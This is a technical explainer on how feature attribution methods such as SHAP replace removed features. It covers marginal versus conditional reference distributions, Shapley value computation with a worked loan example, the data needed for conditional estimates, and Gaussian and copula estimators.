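# Reference Distributions in Feature Attribution and the Data They Require

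## What it means to remove a feature from a model

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its part in that output. A bank can use these scores to tell a rejected applicant how far income or debt lowered the result. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes such explanations as a core requirement wherever people review model outputs, as in fraud detection, credit assessment and healthcare.

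Many feature attribution methods remove features from the model, record how the output changes, and attribute the change to the missing features. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found this mechanism in 26 existing methods, including several of the most widely used. Most models have no defined output when an input is absent, so these methods have to replace the missing value, usually with a draw from a probability distribution. The choice of distribution affects both how much data the attribution needs and what the scores mean.

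### One loan decision

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with three yes-or-no features: high income, low debt, and at least two years in the same job. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, its model is

$$f = 0.2 + 0.3\,\text{income} + 0.2\,\text{debt} + 0.2\,\text{income}\times\text{job}.$$

An applicant with three yeses gets 0.9. The bank also holds records of ten past applicants.

| High income | Low debt | Long job | Past applicants | Model output |
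|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.2 |

For the same model and the same new applicant, the output "without income" depends on the source of the replacement income. Entering 0 gives 0.4, but 0 stands for a low income rather than missing information. The bank could instead use the income of each past applicant in turn and average the outputs. Five of the ten have a high income, so the average is 0.65. If the bank uses only the four past applicants who resemble this one in debt and job, three of whom have a high income, the average rises to 0.775.

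Some notation makes this exact. The model $f$ takes $d$ features, which together form the set $D$. The explained input $x$ is the case under study, here the applicant with three yeses. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that stay at their observed values, while replacements $z$ fill in for the remaining features $\bar S$. The reference distribution $q$ is the distribution that supplies those replacements. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average output under this arrangement:

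$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}\sim q}\big[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\big].$$

When $S$ contains every feature, $v(S)$ is $f(x)$. When $S$ is empty, $v(S)$ is the average output over the reference distribution. The main choices of $q$ follow, each with a method that uses it.

| Removal | Source of the replacement values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$, their distribution given the kept values | SHAP as first defined |
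| Marginal | $p(x_{\bar S})$, joint draws from the data that ignore the kept values | KernelSHAP |
| Product of marginals | $\prod_{j\in\bar S}p(x_j)$, a separate draw for each removed feature | Quantitative Input Influence |
| Uniform | equal probability across each feature's range | IME (2010 version) |
| Fixed baseline | one chosen input, with probability 1 | Occlusion, with zeros |

In the loan example, the income values 0.4, 0.65 and 0.775 come from a fixed baseline, marginal removal and conditional removal, respectively. Marginal removal and the product of marginals give the same value when one feature is removed, but differ when two are removed. If the bank keeps only debt, marginal removal draws income and job together and gives 0.63, because high incomes and long jobs tend to occur together in the records. The product of marginals draws them separately, which loses that link, and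 gives 0.60. Uniform removal also gives 0.60 here, but only because exactly half of the past applicants have each feature.

The marginal $v(S)$ is the average of the ten results obtained by using each past applicant as the fixed baseline once. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that some algorithms compute it this way. The same method does not work for conditional removal, because its $q$ changes with the coalition and with the applicant's own values. For this reason, Merrick and Taly's formula in *The Explanation Game* (2019), which uses a single reference distribution, covers marginal, product and uniform removal but not conditional removal.

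Covert and colleagues specify a method by three decisions: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it studies (such as one output or the loss over a dataset), and how it condenses the results into a summary for each feature. Most options for the first decision are a choice of $q$ in the sense above. Some methods draw no replacements and instead train a separate model for every coalition, or one surrogate model to match the original's outputs when features are missing. A surrogate is trained to approximate the conditional average, so it is best treated as another way to estimate $v(S)$ under conditional removal. Separate models reach the same average only if each of them is optimal, and in practice they may bear little relation to the model being explained.

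Covert and colleagues argue that two techniques do not fully remove a feature. Blurring part of an image leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable. The tabular version of LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, replaces a discrete value with a randomly drawn value that must differ from it, so the replacement still depends on the original.

### From v(S) to a score for each feature

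Three features already give eight values of $v$, and a user wants three scores. The most common summary is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players and $v(S)$ is the payoff of a coalition:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

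The bracket is the change in average output when feature $i$ is added to the coalition $S$. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added one by one in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the change in average output from adding feature $i$, averaged over all orders.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, state the four axioms that single out this formula:

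- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Under marginal removal from the ten past applicants, the loan model has the following values.

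| Features kept | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.53 |
| income | 0.70 |
| debt | 0.63 |
| job | 0.55 |
| income, debt | 0.80 |
| income, job | 0.80 |
| debt, job | 0.65 |
| all three | 0.90 |

Income adds 0.17 when it arrives first, 0.17 after debt, 0.25 after job, and 0.25 when it arrives last. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{0.17}{3}+\tfrac{0.17}{6}+\tfrac{0.25}{6}+\tfrac{0.25}{3}=0.21.$$

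The same calculation gives debt 0.10 and job 0.06. The total is 0.37, the difference between the applicant's output of 0.90 and the average output of 0.53.

The example also shows why no other formula satisfies the axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Any value function that is zero on the empty coalition is a weighted sum of elementary games, each of which equals 1 if a particular group of features is present and 0 otherwise. Within an elementary game, the dummy axiom assigns zero to features outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency split the value equally among those inside it. Linearity then determines the attributions for the weighted sum. After subtracting 0.53 from every entry, the loan table breaks into four such games, with weights of 0.17 for income alone, 0.10 for debt alone, 0.02 for job alone, and 0.08 for income and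 job together. Income and job each receive half of the 0.08, so income gets 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21 and job gets 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06.

The axioms determine unique scores only for a given $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several published methods that apply the Shapley value but give very different results because they build $v$ differently. When $v$ is a conditional average, for example, even a feature that the model ignores can change $v$.

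Other summaries besides Shapley values also depend on $v(S)$. A simpler one leaves out one feature at a time and records $v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})$. On the loan table this gives 0.25 for income and 0.10 each for debt and job. These scores add up to 0.45, more than the 0.37 to be explained, because the joint effect of income and job counts in full toward both features' scores. Another summary adds each feature on its own to the empty coalition, and LIME fits an additive model to the outputs on many perturbed inputs. All of these methods need a rule for what the model does when features are missing, so changing $q$ can change their scores too.

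### Computing cost and data requirement

Shapley values have a reputation for being hard to compute. Chen and colleagues separate this difficulty into two problems: removing features, which means estimating $v(S)$, and coping with the number of coalitions.

A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions, so three features make 8 and twenty make 1,048,576. Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Sampling reduces the computation considerably. A program can draw random orders of arrival and average each feature's contribution over them, which gives an unbiased estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn. KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, samples coalitions and recovers the scores from a weighted linear regression. For some kinds of model, such as decision trees, algorithms can compute exact marginal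 scores without visiting every coalition.

The data requirement is the number of input rows needed to estimate $v(S)$ to a given accuracy, and it depends on $q$. A fixed baseline needs one row and gives $v(S)$ exactly. Under marginal removal, every row in the records can supply replacements for every coalition. Under conditional removal, only rows that match the kept features can be used directly. In the loan example, four of the ten rows matched when debt and job were kept. With many features, there may be almost no matching rows.

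Linearity shows why sampling coalitions cannot repair this. Let the estimated value function be $\hat v = v + e$, where $e$ is the error from having too little data. Then

$$\phi_i(\hat v)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(e).$$

As the number of sampled coalitions grows, the computed scores approach $\phi_i(\hat v)$, but the second term does not change. If the bank overestimates $v$ for the coalition of debt and job by 0.06 and gets the other seven values right, income's score falls by 0.02 and the other two scores rise by 0.01 each. The scores still add up to the correct total, so checking the efficiency axiom does not reveal the error.

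Chen and colleagues compared sampling algorithms on datasets with 10, 79 and 280 features. They used a fixed baseline so that $v(S)$ had no error and any remaining error came from sampling coalitions. On the two smaller datasets, the fastest method was a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement. On the largest, methods that take more samples for features with variable contributions did better.

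Olsen and Christensen kept to problems small enough to enumerate every coalition, to avoid the extra variance from sampling. Their simulation had 8 features, 1,000 training rows, and known conditional distributions. Even with all 256 coalitions enumerated, the estimated scores differed from the true ones by amounts that varied with the method used to estimate $v(S)$.

Leaving out one feature at a time takes little compute because it needs only $d+1$ values of $v$. But every value except $f(x)$ is computed with $d-1$ features fixed, and under conditional removal these coalitions have the fewest matching rows.

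### How SHAP came to have two meanings

Much of the confusion over removal goes back to the paper that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$. They called exact computation challenging and offered two optional simplifications:

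$$\mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}\mid z_S}[f(z)]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)]\;\approx\; f\big(z_S,\mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}]\big).$$

The first step replaces conditional removal with marginal removal by assuming that the features are independent. The second replaces the reference distribution with its mean by assuming that the model is linear. For the loan applicant with only debt kept, the three expressions equal 0.70, 0.63 and 0.60. The first step introduces no error when the kept and removed features are independent, but they are not independent in the bank's records.

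KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator from the same paper, uses marginal removal in practice, and Covert and colleagues report that the SHAP software does so by default. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) still uses marginal removal for data from several sites that record different features, noting that conditional removal would preserve dependencies between features but require estimating high-dimensional conditional distributions. A "SHAP value" in a published analysis may therefore be based on either marginal or conditional removal, and the two can give substantially different values when features are correlated.

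## Why conditional removal needs so much data

The most direct way to estimate $v(S)$ under conditional removal is to average the model's outputs on the rows that match the explained input on $S$. This requires no assumption about the feature distribution, but in most datasets the number of matching rows drops quickly as $S$ grows.

### Exact matches

Let $p_S$ be the probability that a random row agrees with the explained input on every feature in $S$. Among $n$ independent rows, the expected number of matches is $n\,p_S$. If the features are binary, independent of one another and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each kept feature halves this number, so a coalition of $k$ features has $n/2^k$ expected matches.

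| Kept features $k$ | Expected matches in 1,000 rows | Rows for one expected match | Rows for 100 expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 200 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

A dataset large enough to expect one match still has a 37% chance of containing none, and a single match gives one output instead of an average. If the outputs on matching inputs have standard deviation $\sigma_S$, the average over $m$ matches has a standard error of $\sigma_S/\sqrt m$. With $\sigma_S=0.2$, a standard error of 0.02 requires 100 matches, or about 105 million rows when the coalition has 20 features.

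Real features are rarely independent or evenly split, which gives common inputs more matching records and rare inputs fewer. In the bank's ten records from the loan example, the applicant with three yeses has three exact matches. Ten rows of independent, evenly split features would contain 1.25 such matches on average. An applicant with a high income, high debt and a long job has only one. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the input being explained as well as on the size of the coalition.

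When the features have finitely many combinations of values, adding rows eventually solves the problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) constructs a confidence interval for the average response at each combination from the mean of the rows that match it exactly. The interval is valid for any distribution with a bounded response, and its expected length shrinks to zero as the number of rows grows. However, the number of rows needed can be large. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that even a large dataset often assigns zero probability to plausible inputs.

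In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) show that the boundary between discrete and continuous behaviour depends on the effective support size $M$, the smallest number of feature combinations that together hold most of the probability. A dataset of $n$ rows contains about $n^2/2$ pairs of rows, and if all $M$ combinations are equally likely, each pair matches with probability $1/M$. When $M$ is much larger than $n^2$, hardly any combination appears twice, so discrete features behave like continuous ones and an interval that is valid for every distribution cannot shrink towards zero length. When $M$ is much smaller than $n^2$, the best achievable length is of order $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$, which can shrink towards zero.

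For twenty evenly split binary features, $M$ is about a million and $M^{1/4}=32$. The ratio $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$ is about 1 for a bank with 1,000 rows, which is right at the boundary. It falls to 0.32 with 10,000 rows and to 0.03 with a million. This requirement is more lenient than the one in the table of exact matches, because Lee and Barber start from a guessed function and use the repeated combinations only to check how far off the guess is overall. However, their guarantee holds on average over new inputs and can fail for a particular applicant. Knowing the exact distribution of the kept features would not improve the bound, because the uncertainty is in the response given those features, which for $v(S)$ means the model's output as the removed features vary.

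### Near matches

A continuous feature such as income in cents almost never repeats exactly, so an estimator has to use rows that are merely close. With many features, even the closest rows are far away.

Suppose each of $k$ features runs from 0 to 1 and the rows are spread uniformly over the resulting cube. A smaller cube that holds a fraction $r$ of the rows has sides of length $r^{1/k}$. With one feature, the nearest 1% of rows span 1% of the range. With three features, a cube that holds 10% of the rows spans almost half of each range (LMU Munich lecture slides, *Introduction to Machine Learning*). Bourel (2019) calculates in *Curse of dimensionality* that with ten features, a cube with 1% of the rows has sides of 0.63, and one with 10% has sides of 0.80. A bank that matched a typical applicant to the nearest 1% of rows on ten such features would average over people from about the 19th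 to the 81st percentile of income and of every other feature.

Requiring rows to be closer to the applicant leaves too few of them. If a row must lie within 0.1 of the applicant on each of ten features, the matching rows fall in a cube with sides of 0.2, which holds about one row in ten million.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, treat this choice as a regression problem, with the kept features as predictors and the model's output as the response. Their estimator first measures the distance $D_i$ between each row $x^i$ and the explained input on the kept features alone. It then weights the rows by distance and averages:

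$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S,x^i_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Each row contributes only its values for the removed features, while the kept features stay at the explained input's values. The width $h$ controls how quickly a row's weight falls with distance. Reducing $h$ concentrates the weight on fewer, closer rows, which lowers the bias but raises the variance.

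As $h$ grows without limit, all rows receive equal weight and the formula becomes marginal removal. An analyst with too few rows for a large coalition needs a large $h$ to keep the variance down, and so moves towards marginal removal without having chosen it. The scores may be labelled "conditional" even though they come largely from averages that ignore the kept values.

### The best possible rate

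The rate at which such estimates can improve with more data depends on the number of kept features $k$ and on the smoothness $s$ of the conditional average, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has.

Consider an estimator that uses the $m$ nearest of $n$ rows. Averaging $m$ outputs leaves a variance of order $1/m$. The $m$ rows take up a fraction $m/n$ of the data, so they extend to a distance of order $(m/n)^{1/k}$, a relation that *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) restates in its summary of the classical analysis. Over that distance, a function of smoothness $s$ can depart from a suitable local fit by the distance to the power $s$. The squared error is then of order

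$$\frac1m+\left(\frac mn\right)^{2s/k}.$$

The two terms balance at $m=n^{2s/(2s+k)}$, where the squared error is of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+k)}.$$

The error itself is the square root of this, $n^{-s/(2s+k)}$, so halving it takes $2^{(2s+k)/s}$ times as many rows.

| Kept features $k$ | Data needed to halve the error, $s=1$ | Data needed to halve the error, $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | about 6 times |
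| 3 | 32 times | about 11 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 128 times |
| 20 | about 4.2 million times | 4,096 times |

Halving the error of an estimate of a fixed number of parameters takes 4 times the data, however many features there are. By contrast, at $k=20$ and $s=2$, a bank whose estimate was off by 0.10 with 1,000 rows would need about 4 million rows to reach an error of 0.05, and nearly 17 billion to reach 0.025.

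A better estimator would not remove the need for this much data. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, Stone (1980) proved that $n^{-s/(2s+k)}$ is the best rate for estimating a function at a single point, and that fitting a polynomial to the nearby rows achieves it. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, Stone (1982) found the same exponent for the average error over a whole region.

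The argument for the lower limit compares any conditional average with the same function plus a bump at the explained input. The bump has width $h$ and height $h^s$, about the tallest that smoothness $s$ allows. About $nh^k$ rows fall under the bump, and each shifts by at most $h^s$ against noise of a fixed size, so together they provide evidence of order $nh^k\cdot h^{2s}$ for distinguishing the two functions. If $h=n^{-1/(2s+k)}$, this quantity stays constant as $n$ grows, and any method will confuse the two functions with a probability that does not shrink. Because they differ by $h^s=n^{-s/(2s+k)}$ at the explained input, no method's error can be guaranteed to shrink faster than that rate.

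This result applies to the hardest functions of a given smoothness. A particular model and dataset may be much easier, but an analyst usually can't tell. Lee and Barber note that a confidence interval can shrink at the classical rate only if the smoothness is known. An estimate of $v(S)$ can therefore be quite accurate even when the analyst has no valid way to show this from the data.

### Large coalitions count as much as small ones

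None of this would matter much if Shapley values relied mainly on small coalitions, where matches are plentiful. They do not. Among the coalitions that exclude feature $i$, there are $\binom{d-1}{k}$ with $k$ members, and each has weight $k!\,(d-k-1)!/d!$. The total weight of size $k$ is

$$\binom{d-1}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}=\frac1d,$$

the same for every size from 0 to $d-1$. In terms of random orders, feature $i$ is equally likely to arrive first, last or anywhere in between.

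With 20 features, half of each score comes from adding the feature to coalitions of ten or more members. In 1,000 rows of evenly split binary data, each of those coalitions has fewer than one expected match. Only the full coalition needs no matching rows, because its value is $f(x)$.

Sampling coalitions does not avoid the large ones either. KernelSHAP samples coalitions of size $k$ with total weight proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$, which favours the smallest and the largest. With 20 features, it draws coalitions of 19 members about five times as often as coalitions of ten. If an analyst left large coalitions out, the result would no longer be the Shapley value, and the scores would generally not add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output.

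Some errors in $v(S)$ cancel when the scores are computed. If every estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, each score is within $2\varepsilon$, since the weights sum to one and each bracket contains two values. An error common to all coalitions of one size cancels, because the coalitions of that size with feature $i$ and those without it have the same total weight and opposite signs. Distortion in the ranking of features comes from errors that differ between coalitions of the same size. Sparse data produce many such errors, since one set of ten features may have a dozen matching rows and another none.

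### Matching on the empirical distribution

Sundararajan and Najmi studied what happens when an analyst ignores these problems and computes conditional Shapley values directly from the training data. Their algorithm puts the features in some order and starts with the average output over all rows. For each feature in turn, it deletes the remaining rows whose value for that feature differs from the explained input's, recomputes the average, and assigns the change to that feature. A feature's score is the average of its changes over every possible order.

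Matching the applicant with three yeses on debt, then job, then income reduces the ten records to five, then four, then three. The average output rises from 0.53 to 0.70, 0.775 and 0.90, so in this order debt gets 0.17, job 0.075 and income 0.125. Averaged over all six orders, the scores are 0.17 for income, 0.10 for debt and 0.10 for job.

Rows can only leave the set as features arrive, never return. If the explained input is one of the training rows and each of its feature values is unique, the first feature in any order removes every other row. The average jumps straight to $f(x)$, the first feature takes the whole difference, and the rest get zero. Each feature comes first equally often, so

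$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-v(\emptyset)}{d}\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

All features get equal scores, however the model uses them. Suppose the bank adds the applicant to its records and stores exact amounts for income, debt and time in the job, while the model still converts each amount to yes or no. The average over the eleven records is 0.56, and each of the three scores becomes 0.11. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the scores no longer show which feature mattered.

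Exact matching is also unstable for the same reason. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with data on ten features of 442 diabetes patients: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They trained a linear model to predict disease progression after a year and explained its output for 20 patients. With the data as recorded, the scores varied between features, and body mass index had a wider spread of scores than sex. They note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten features' scores identical for each patient.

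The obvious remedy is to count near matches, but this requires choosing how close two values must be. Sundararajan and Najmi treated values as equal if they differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and then raised the threshold to 0.2. They found no clear basis for choosing a threshold, even though the choice changed the scores, visibly for one of the blood measurements.

A rough calculation suggests why the width matters so much in this example. The training set had about 330 patients. If the features were independent and normally distributed, a patient who is average in every respect would have about 26 others within 0.1 standard deviations on one feature, two on two features, and 0.2 on three. Doubling the width gives about 52, 8 and 1.3, and 0.2 on four features. By then the patient is usually the only row left, so every later feature in the order gets zero and the scores reflect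 little more than the first two or three features. The real features are correlated, so the true counts are probably higher, but patients further from the average would have fewer matches.

A very wide setting fails in the opposite way. Every row matches every coalition, so the average never changes and all scores are zero. The weighted estimator of Aas and colleagues instead approaches marginal removal as its width grows. The two methods differ because Sundararajan and Najmi average the outputs of the nearby rows without inserting the explained input's kept values into them.

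### What reduces the requirement

One advantage of attribution over ordinary regression is that the rows need no labels. The bank needed past applicants whose loans had been repaid or defaulted on to train its model, but it can estimate $v(S)$ from applicants' features alone, since the model supplies the outputs. It can therefore also use applications from last week, or from people it turned down, if they belong to the population of interest. Unlabelled records are often far more plentiful than labelled ones. But running the model more often on the same rows does not help, because the missing information is how the removed features vary given the kept ones. Olsen and Christensen describe this conditional distribution as typically unknown.

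The bank also needs only a mean, which it can estimate by direct regression. An estimate of the joint density of all the features would let it compute every $v(S)$, but Stone showed that the error of a density estimate falls at the same rate as that of a regression, with the dimension equal to the number of features in the density. When the coalition contains one of 20 features and $s=2$, a direct regression needs about 6 times the data to halve its error, while an estimate of the full density needs 4,096 times. The advantage of regression shrinks as the coalition grows, and with 19 kept features the two are almost equally hard. This fits the results of Aas and colleagues, whose weighted average did well only up to about three kept features. In *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) also expect the weighted average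 to need a large dataset when there are many features.

Less noise also reduces the data needed. The noise in this regression comes from the removed features, so it is small when the kept features nearly determine them, and a handful of matching rows may then be enough. Stone remarks that the classical limit probably no longer applies if the noise vanishes at the point of interest. But Kohler (2013) showed in *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems* that even with no noise, and with a free choice of where to observe the function, the best average error is of order $n^{-s/k}$. For $s=2$ and $k=20$, halving the error still takes 1,024 times the data.

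Dependence between features can make a much bigger difference. If twenty measurements of one patient all follow from a few underlying conditions, the rows lie close to a low-dimensional surface in the 20-dimensional space. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that the error of a nearest-neighbour average depends on this smaller dimension. He measures it by how quickly the share of data inside a ball around the explained input falls as the ball shrinks. In $q$ dimensions, halving the radius divides the share by about $2^q$. The analyst need not find the surface or know $q$. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a similar result for data on smooth surfaces.

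If 20 kept features had only three real degrees of freedom, halving the error at $s=1$ would take 32 times as much data instead of 4.2 million times as much. Discrete features can have similar structure. Lee and Barber point out that most combinations of categories may be extremely unlikely in real data, so the effective support can grow much more slowly than the number of possible combinations.

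Conditional removal can need less data when strong dependence keeps the features near a low-dimensional surface. Dependence is also the reason to use conditional removal, since marginal removal gives the same answer when features are independent. The hard cases have features too dependent for marginal draws to give the conditional answer but not dependent enough to lie near such a surface. Unusual inputs are also harder, because Kpotufe's bound is best when a small neighbourhood of the explained input holds a large share of the data, as it does for a typical applicant.

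If the conditional average changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the bias of a nearest-neighbour estimate is at most $\lambda$ times the distance to the farthest row it uses. A smooth model alone does not guarantee a smooth conditional average. If many people retire at 65, the distribution of income given age changes abruptly at that age, and so can $v(S)$ for a coalition that keeps age and removes income.

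A simpler bound on the error requires no smoothness. An estimator that inserts the explained input's kept values, as Aas and colleagues' does, averages outputs of the form $f(x_S,z_{\bar S})$. The true $v(S)$ is also an average of such outputs, so the error cannot exceed their range. In the loan example, the output is 0.7 or 0.9 when only job is removed, so the error is at most 0.2 whichever rows the estimator uses. When only income is removed, the output is 0.4 or 0.9, so the error is at most 0.5. Large coalitions have the fewest matching rows, but this does little harm if the model depends only weakly on the few removed features.

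Averages over many inputs are easier to estimate than one applicant's scores. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) estimates how much each feature contributes to the variation in a model's output across a population. This average uses all rows, while a valid interval for a single input's score would have to rely on rows near that input, which become fewer with each kept feature. In a simulation with five independent features and 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of the repetitions.

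The proof behind these intervals requires the error in the estimated dependence between features to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The classical rate is that fast only if $s$ exceeds half the number of features, so a 20-feature distribution would need more than ten derivatives. Gnasso's simulation met the condition because it used a Gaussian form for the dependence, which was correct for the simulated data.

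## Assumptions that make conditional estimates affordable

When twenty features are kept, almost no applicants in a bank's records match the one being explained. Estimating $v(S)$ therefore means using rows that do not match, which requires an assumption about what can be inferred from them. Some estimators assume a form for the feature distribution and draw replacement values from it, while others assume a form for the conditional average and fit it directly. A thousand rows can be enough if the assumption is good, but a bad assumption causes error that may remain however many rows are added.

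### Gaussian features

The strictest of these assumptions is that all the features jointly follow a normal distribution. Aas and colleagues estimate its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training rows. Given the kept values, the removed features are then also normal. Their mean and covariance depend on the matrix $B=\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$, which holds the coefficients of a linear regression of the removed features on the kept ones:

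$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+B\,(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\mid S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

The block $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ holds the covariances between removed and kept features. A program draws values for the removed features from the conditional distribution, combines each draw with the applicant's kept values, and averages the model's outputs.

Suppose income and savings, measured in standard deviations from their means, have a correlation of 0.8. For an applicant whose income is 1.5 standard deviations above average, the program draws savings from a normal distribution with mean $0.8\times1.5=1.2$ and variance $1-0.8^2=0.36$.

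With $d$ features there are $d$ means and $d(d+1)/2$ variances and covariances, or $d(d+3)/2$ parameters in total. For 20 features that is 230 parameters, and they are the same for all of the million or so coalitions. Every row helps to estimate them, whether or not it resembles the applicant. With 1,000 rows, the estimate of a correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01, and quadrupling the number of rows halves that error. The advantage is smaller when one kept feature nearly duplicates another, because inverting $\Sigma_{SS}$ then amplifies small errors.

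A covariance matrix describes only linear relationships. If $x_1$ is standard normal and $x_2=x_1^2$, their correlation is zero, even though $x_1$ determines $x_2$ completely. For an input with $x_1=2$, the true $x_2$ is 4, but under the Gaussian model it is sampled from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 2, as it would be for any other $x_1$. More rows don't correct this error, because the estimated correlation converges to zero.

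The error is smaller when the model being explained is linear, because $v(S)$ then depends only on the conditional mean of the removed features. The formula for $\mu_{\bar S\mid S}$ gives the best linear approximation to that mean under any distribution.

### Copulas

Incomes and debts are usually skewed, which rules out a joint normal distribution. Any multivariate distribution consists of one distribution for each feature plus a copula, which is the joint distribution of the features' percentile ranks. Skew can therefore be modeled separately from the dependence between features.

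Aas and colleagues use a Gaussian copula. The program converts each value to its percentile in the training data, then to the standard normal value at that percentile. It applies the Gaussian formulas on this scale to draw values for the removed features. It then converts the draws back using each feature's observed distribution, so an income draw at the 90th percentile becomes the 90th-percentile income. For 20 features, this requires 190 correlations and 20 one-dimensional distributions, all of which can be estimated from the full dataset.

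The assumption now concerns only the dependence between features, but it can still be wrong. If $x_2=x_1^2$, changing the scale of $x_2$ does not make it correlated with $x_1$. A single correlation per pair also cannot describe features that move together closely at low values and loosely at high ones. Both the copula and the plain Gaussian model require categorical features to be encoded as numbers first.

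Vine copulas relax the Gaussian form by building the joint dependence from pairs. For three features with percentile ranks $u_1,u_2,u_3$, the copula density is

$$c(u_1,u_2,u_3)=c_{12}(u_1,u_2)\,c_{23}(u_2,u_3)\,c_{13\mid2}(u_{1\mid2},u_{3\mid2}),$$

where $u_{1\mid2}$ is the percentile of feature 1 among cases with the same value of feature 2. Twenty features need 190 such pairs. Each pair is a two-dimensional problem, so an analyst can estimate it without assuming a curve or a formula, and the difficulty of each estimate does not grow with $d$. Aas, Nagler and colleagues applied such non-parametric vines to Shapley values in 2021.

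This method relies on the "simplifying assumption" that $c_{13\mid2}$ has the same form at every value of feature 2. If feature 2 is time in the job, income and debt must have the same kind of dependence among new employees as among people with thirty years' service. When they do not, the fit converges to the nearest simplified vine rather than to the true distribution. Gnasso notes that, for large $d$, analysts can also truncate the vine by treating the pairs that condition on many features as independent. This cuts the number of pairs to estimate from order $d^2$ to order $d$.

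### Similar rows for small coalitions

Aas and colleagues' weighted average assumes no particular distribution, only that applicants with similar kept values have similar removed ones. It measures the distance to row $i$ by

$$D_i^2=\frac{(x_S-x_S^i)^\top\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-x_S^i)}{|S|},$$

which discounts differences that two correlated features share. After converting distances to weights, the program keeps the closest rows that together hold, for instance, 90% of the total weight.

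The result depends on the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. If the features are strongly dependent, the bandwidth should be small, because distant rows would supply the wrong replacement values. A large bandwidth works when features are nearly independent, since it uses more rows and adds little bias. Aas and colleagues choose the bandwidth with a corrected Akaike criterion, which adds a penalty for flexibility to the log of the residual variance. Doing this for every coalition and every applicant is slow, so they also tried one bandwidth for each coalition size, and a fixed value of 0.1.

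The fixed value shows why large coalitions are a problem. With ten independent normal features and 2,000 rows, the nearest row gets about eight times the weight of the second nearest, by a rough calculation, so the weighted average is often little more than one applicant's output.

For this reason Aas and colleagues use the weighted average for coalitions of up to three features and a Gaussian model or Gaussian copula for the rest. They choose the limit of three ad hoc and suggest cross-validation as an alternative. With 20 features, only 1,350 of the roughly one million coalitions are small enough for the weighted average. Because every coalition size counts equally in a Shapley value, 80% of the weight in each score falls on adding the feature to coalitions of four or more. The combined method is therefore mostly parametric when there are many features.

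In their hardest simulation, they trained a boosted-tree model on 2,000 rows with ten skewed and heavy-tailed features. The table gives the average absolute error of the scores over 1,000 explained cases.

| Estimator | Error of the scores |
|---|---|
| Marginal removal (KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
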